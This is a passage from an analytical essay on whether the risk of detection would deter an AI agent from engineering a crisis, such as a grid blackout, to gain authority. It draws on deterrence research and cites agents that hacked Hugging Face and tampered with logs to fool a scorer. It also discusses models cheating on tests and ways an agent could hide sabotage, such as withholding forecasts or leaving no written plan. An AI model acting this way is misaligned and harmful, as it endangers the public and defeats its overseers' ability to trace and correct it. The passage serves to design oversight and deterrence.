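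An AI with little to lose is harder to deter. As *L* approaches zero, the threshold approaches 1, so even near-certain detection would not deter it. Many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did next, because they had already seen an answer they should not have had. Other agents sought them out for experiments that would probably ruin their tasks. One had a large budget left but agreed after reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." These agents were risking only a test result, but a model that its developer will retire next month could have similarly little to lose.

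Finally, the calculation assumes that the crisis does not protect the AI from the consequences. Suppose the blackout gives the maintenance agent control of the switches, and the inquiry reports a year later. By then the company may depend on the agent so heavily that the chance of the company acting on the report is 20% instead of 80%. The detection risk then falls to about 5%.

A company could guard against this by deciding in advance not to give any AI system more authority after a crisis until the inquiry has finished. This would both reduce *G* and keep the company able to act, even if nobody ever traced the blackout to the agent. However, the company would have to wait for help from an agent that was probably innocent.

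### When one copy gets caught

If people discover that one copy of a model engineered a crisis, they may stop trusting every copy. Suppose a thousand companies use the same model as the grid company, and each copy's existing position is worth a tenth of *G*, the amount the maintenance agent could gain from a blackout. If the developer withdrew the model, the copies together would lose 100 times *G*, and the threshold would fall to about 1%.

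This would restrain only an AI that counts the other copies' losses as its own. The Hugging Face attack gives some evidence that agents might. Wijk and colleagues found agents that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, sometimes describing this as altruistic. But in that case, concern for other agents encouraged the attack. An agent willing to sacrifice its own position for the group may be harder to deter than one that isn't, unless it believes the whole group will suffer.

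It is also doubtful that the whole group would suffer. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had run most of the agents in the attack, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part, was still publicly available when the investigators published their report. A developer would lose much more by withdrawing a model that many businesses depend on than by shelving a research model.

### Certainty and severity

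The criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes in *Deterrence* that the certainty of being caught deters people more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, says that even draconian punishment deters poorly if criminals think they have only a slim chance of being caught.

Durlauf and Nagin separate the two effects by holding the expected penalty constant, which means that a higher chance of punishment comes with a proportionately lighter one. The same can be done with *q* and *L*. In this table, *G* is 1 and the expected penalty, *q* times *L*, is always 0.864:

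| Detection risk | Loss if caught | Average value of an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 10.8% | 8 | +0.03 |
| 21.6% | 4 | −0.08 |
| 43.2% | 2 | −0.30 |

The attempt is worth making in the first row and clearly not in the last. If getting caught cancels the AI's gain as well as imposing a penalty, a higher risk of detection reduces the attempt's expected payoff in two ways. The certainty of detection then matters more than the severity of the penalty, even for an AI that makes no errors of judgement.

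Some explanations of how people respond to punishment apply less well to AI. The National Institute of Justice says harsher sentences fail to deter crime partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes, but an AI might know its developer's policies in detail. According to a research brief from the Minnesota House of Representatives, planned crimes are easier to deter than crimes caused by addiction or sudden emotion. Engineering a crisis takes planning, which suggests that an AI considering it could be easier to deter than many human offenders.

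The criminologists Paternoster and Iovanni discuss a hypothesis that severity matters only once punishment is likely enough to be a credible threat. The calculation has no such minimum, since a large enough loss could make up for any detection risk, however low. If *q* were 1%, though, the loss would have to be 99 times the gain. A developer has no harsher penalty than shutting down a model and all its copies, so raising *q* is usually more practical. A harsher penalty also gives an agent more reason to hide what it has done.

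### When better attribution weakens deterrence

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that better attribution doesn't always deter more attacks. The paper, written with cyberattacks between countries in mind, analyses a game with several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker gets a chance to attack. The defender then receives imperfect evidence about whether anybody attacked and who it was, and decides whom to punish, if anyone. The defender is worse off if it punishes an innocent party, so it needs to be fairly sure who attacked before punishing anyone.

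The defender can make three kinds of mistake. In a false alarm, it sees an attack that never happened. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt to get into its voter database, but hackers working for the Michigan Democratic Party had staged it as a test. In a detection failure, the defender misses a real attack, as Iran did with Stuxnet. In a misidentification, it blames the wrong party. In 1998 American investigators at first attributed intrusions into military computers to Iraq, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

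An attacker in this game compares what it would gain with how much an attack would *raise* its chance of punishment. If people might punish it anyway, it has less reason to hold back. The earlier calculation left this out. Let *q*₀ be the chance that the company shuts the maintenance agent down over a blackout it had nothing to do with. The attempt is then unattractive only when

$$q > \frac{G + q_0 L}{G + L}$$

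If *q*₀ is 5% and *L* is four times *G*, the threshold rises from 0.20 to 0.24, and a detection risk of 0.22 no longer deters the agent. If people acted on rumours like those that blamed AI for the outages of November 2026, they could make engineering a real crisis more attractive to an AI.

Baliga and colleagues identify four changes that always strengthen deterrence in their game and two that can weaken it. The examples from the power grid in this table are only rough parallels:

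| Change in the defender's evidence | Effect | Possible example on a power grid |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens | Preventing ordinary blackouts, so that investigators have fewer innocent ones to suspect |
| Detecting more attacks while identifying attackers equally well | Strengthens | Investigating small outages as carefully as large ones |
| Detecting more attacks and always identifying the attacker correctly | Strengthens | Giving each agent a login that nobody else can use |
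| Missing an attack instead of detecting it without enough evidence to punish | Strengthens | Dropping an alert that can't tell the agent from an intruder |
| Detecting more attacks that are especially hard to attribute | Can weaken | Adding such an alert |
| Refining evidence that was already strong enough for punishment | Can weaken | Searching for a written plan, and doubting the other evidence if there isn't one |

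The first row implies that trimming trees and correcting relay settings could help to deter sabotage, because each blackout would be more suspicious if ordinary ones were rare. At present, an AI's sabotage could be mistaken for an accident, much as one attacker's actions in the game can be blamed on another. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less, so the others attack more too.

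Baliga and colleagues show how better detection can backfire with an example in which Israel and Saudi Arabia might each attack Iran, which retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who was responsible. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks but never mistakes one for a Saudi attack. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then improves its detection and catches every Israeli attack, but mistakes a third of them for Saudi attacks. It can't be sure enough to retaliate for attacks that look Saudi, so Saudi Arabia attacks more. Some of those Saudi attacks look Israeli, so Iran also becomes less sure who is responsible for attacks that look Israeli. In the end, both countries attack at every opportunity and Iran never retaliates.

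In another example, the only possible attacker is North Korea. Suspicious traffic comes from North Korean servers in three quarters of its attacks, but also on a quarter of the occasions when it does not attack. The United States retaliates if it is at least 50% sure, and North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities. American analysts then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses and that they find in a quarter of attacks. Their evidence is now strictly better, yet North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities. Suspicious traffic without the code is weaker evidence than suspicious traffic was before, so the United States retaliates in a third of those cases, down from two thirds.

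Investigators of the power cut could weaken deterrence in the same way. If they learn that agents sometimes write down their plans, they will be more willing to clear an agent that left no written plan. Clearing it may be right in a particular case, but doing so rewards agents for writing nothing down.

Whether a milder penalty weakens deterrence depends on what it replaces. A company that can remove an agent's write access instead of shutting it down may choose the milder penalty whenever it is unsure. This weakens deterrence if the company would otherwise have shut the agent down, but strengthens it if the company would otherwise have done nothing.

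The defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance, but not a policy of punishing every suspicious event. The best policy may be harsher when the evidence is clear and more lenient when it is ambiguous. For example, the grid company could announce that it will shut down any agent that changes a schedule without authorisation and causes an outage, but will not shut one down merely because it was running during an outage.

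Baliga and colleagues also extend the game to false flags, and find that an attacker is more likely to imitate a rival that is more aggressive or whose attacks are easier to detect and identify. After the break-ins of 2026, human attackers have more reason to make their work look like an AI agent's.

These results depend on the assumptions that players calculate perfectly and that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is, so they are more useful as warnings than as predictions about any particular AI.

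### What agents do when they expect a check

OpenAI's agents wrongly expected a check, but that did not persuade the ones in the attack to give up. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions, and looser criteria put the figure at about 50%. These agents wanted to fool the scorer rather than people.

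The agents probably broke into Hugging Face partly because they expected their answers to be checked. If they had known that their answers would pass, they would have had much less reason to attack. They might still have cheated, but the damage would probably have stayed inside the test.

This evidence is seriously incomplete because the investigators studied only agents that had used the shared message board, a small fraction of those OpenAI had launched. An agent that accepted failure because it expected a check would probably not have been among those studied. So the incident shows that scrutiny can redirect an agent's effort into concealment, but not how often scrutiny deters agents altogether.

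Concealment also had drawbacks for the agents. Several appear to have crashed or lost the ability to use their tools while experimenting with it. They also wrote openly about their efforts, apparently because they assumed the scorer would not read their reasoning.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports mixed evidence from a controlled experiment on whether the risk of detection deters AI models from cheating. The researchers gave models programming tasks in which one test contradicted the written specification, so a model could pass every test only by cheating. In half the runs, they told the model that a human auditor would review every change to the files. Across the five models in the main study, they could not confidently distinguish the notice's effect from chance. Two Claude models never cheated in any condition, so the notice could not have improved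 their behaviour. In one of two models tested later, cheating fell from 95% of runs without the notice to 43% with it.

The notice mentioned a check but no penalty, which may partly explain why it had so little effect. Ozer and Nti got a much better result by adding a sentence saying that the specification took priority over a contradictory test. With that sentence, there was no cheating in any of the 280 runs. Clearer instructions are a better remedy than surveillance for an agent that cheats because its instructions conflict, but they would do much less to stop an AI that knew what people wanted and was pursuing something else.

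Companies must also decide how much to tell an agent about its monitoring. A check can deter an agent only if the agent knows about it, but the agent can more easily avoid a check it understands well. Baliga and colleagues note that better evidence cannot hurt a defender if attackers are unaware of the improvement. A sensible compromise is to tell agents that there are several independent checks, some covering records held by other organisations, without saying what each one looks for. Even this could push a determined agent towards acts that leave fewer records.

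### Whether an engineered crisis would be worth the risk

The main argument that an AI would find the strategy attractive is that its involvement could stay hidden. A small act can set off a large failure that looks like an accident, and investigators may stop looking once they find a familiar cause. People may also give the AI more authority before an inquiry begins.

But the complexity that hides the AI's role also makes its plan unreliable. An agent that disables two power lines may cause no blackout, or one so large that the company never trusts automated scheduling again. A crisis could also easily make people less willing to turn to AI for help, even if they never learned that an AI caused it. After the FAA's ground stop, people quickly suspected the agency's new AI tool.

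An AI could instead gain influence by doing its job well, which was Scott Alexander's objection to the story of Sable. Let *H* be what the maintenance agent would gain from ordinary good work over the same period. The crisis now has to be worth more than *H*, so it is unattractive when

$$q > \frac{G - H}{G + L}$$

If *H* is half of *G* and *L* is four times *G*, the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If good work would bring as much influence as the crisis, the agent would gain nothing extra by causing the crisis, even with no risk of detection.

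This argument is strong when the AI can wait. It is much weaker for a model that its developer will soon replace, or for an agent that people have firmly refused to give more authority, because *H* is then close to zero and the AI may also have little to lose. A patient AI in wide use would probably do better to avoid engineering a crisis, so the greater danger may come from an AI with a deadline.

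Deterrence is also weaker if the agent lets a crisis happen instead of causing one. If the agent withholds a forecast of an overload, investigators might have only a 5% chance of tracing the blackout to the agent. With the other probabilities unchanged, *q* is under 4%. The agent can't choose when an overload will happen, but it loses very little by waiting for one.

The grid company could reduce that advantage by requiring the agent to send its forecast to the control room every hour. To hide an overload, the agent would have to send a false forecast or miss a report, and either would leave a record that engineers could check against that day's weather and demand.
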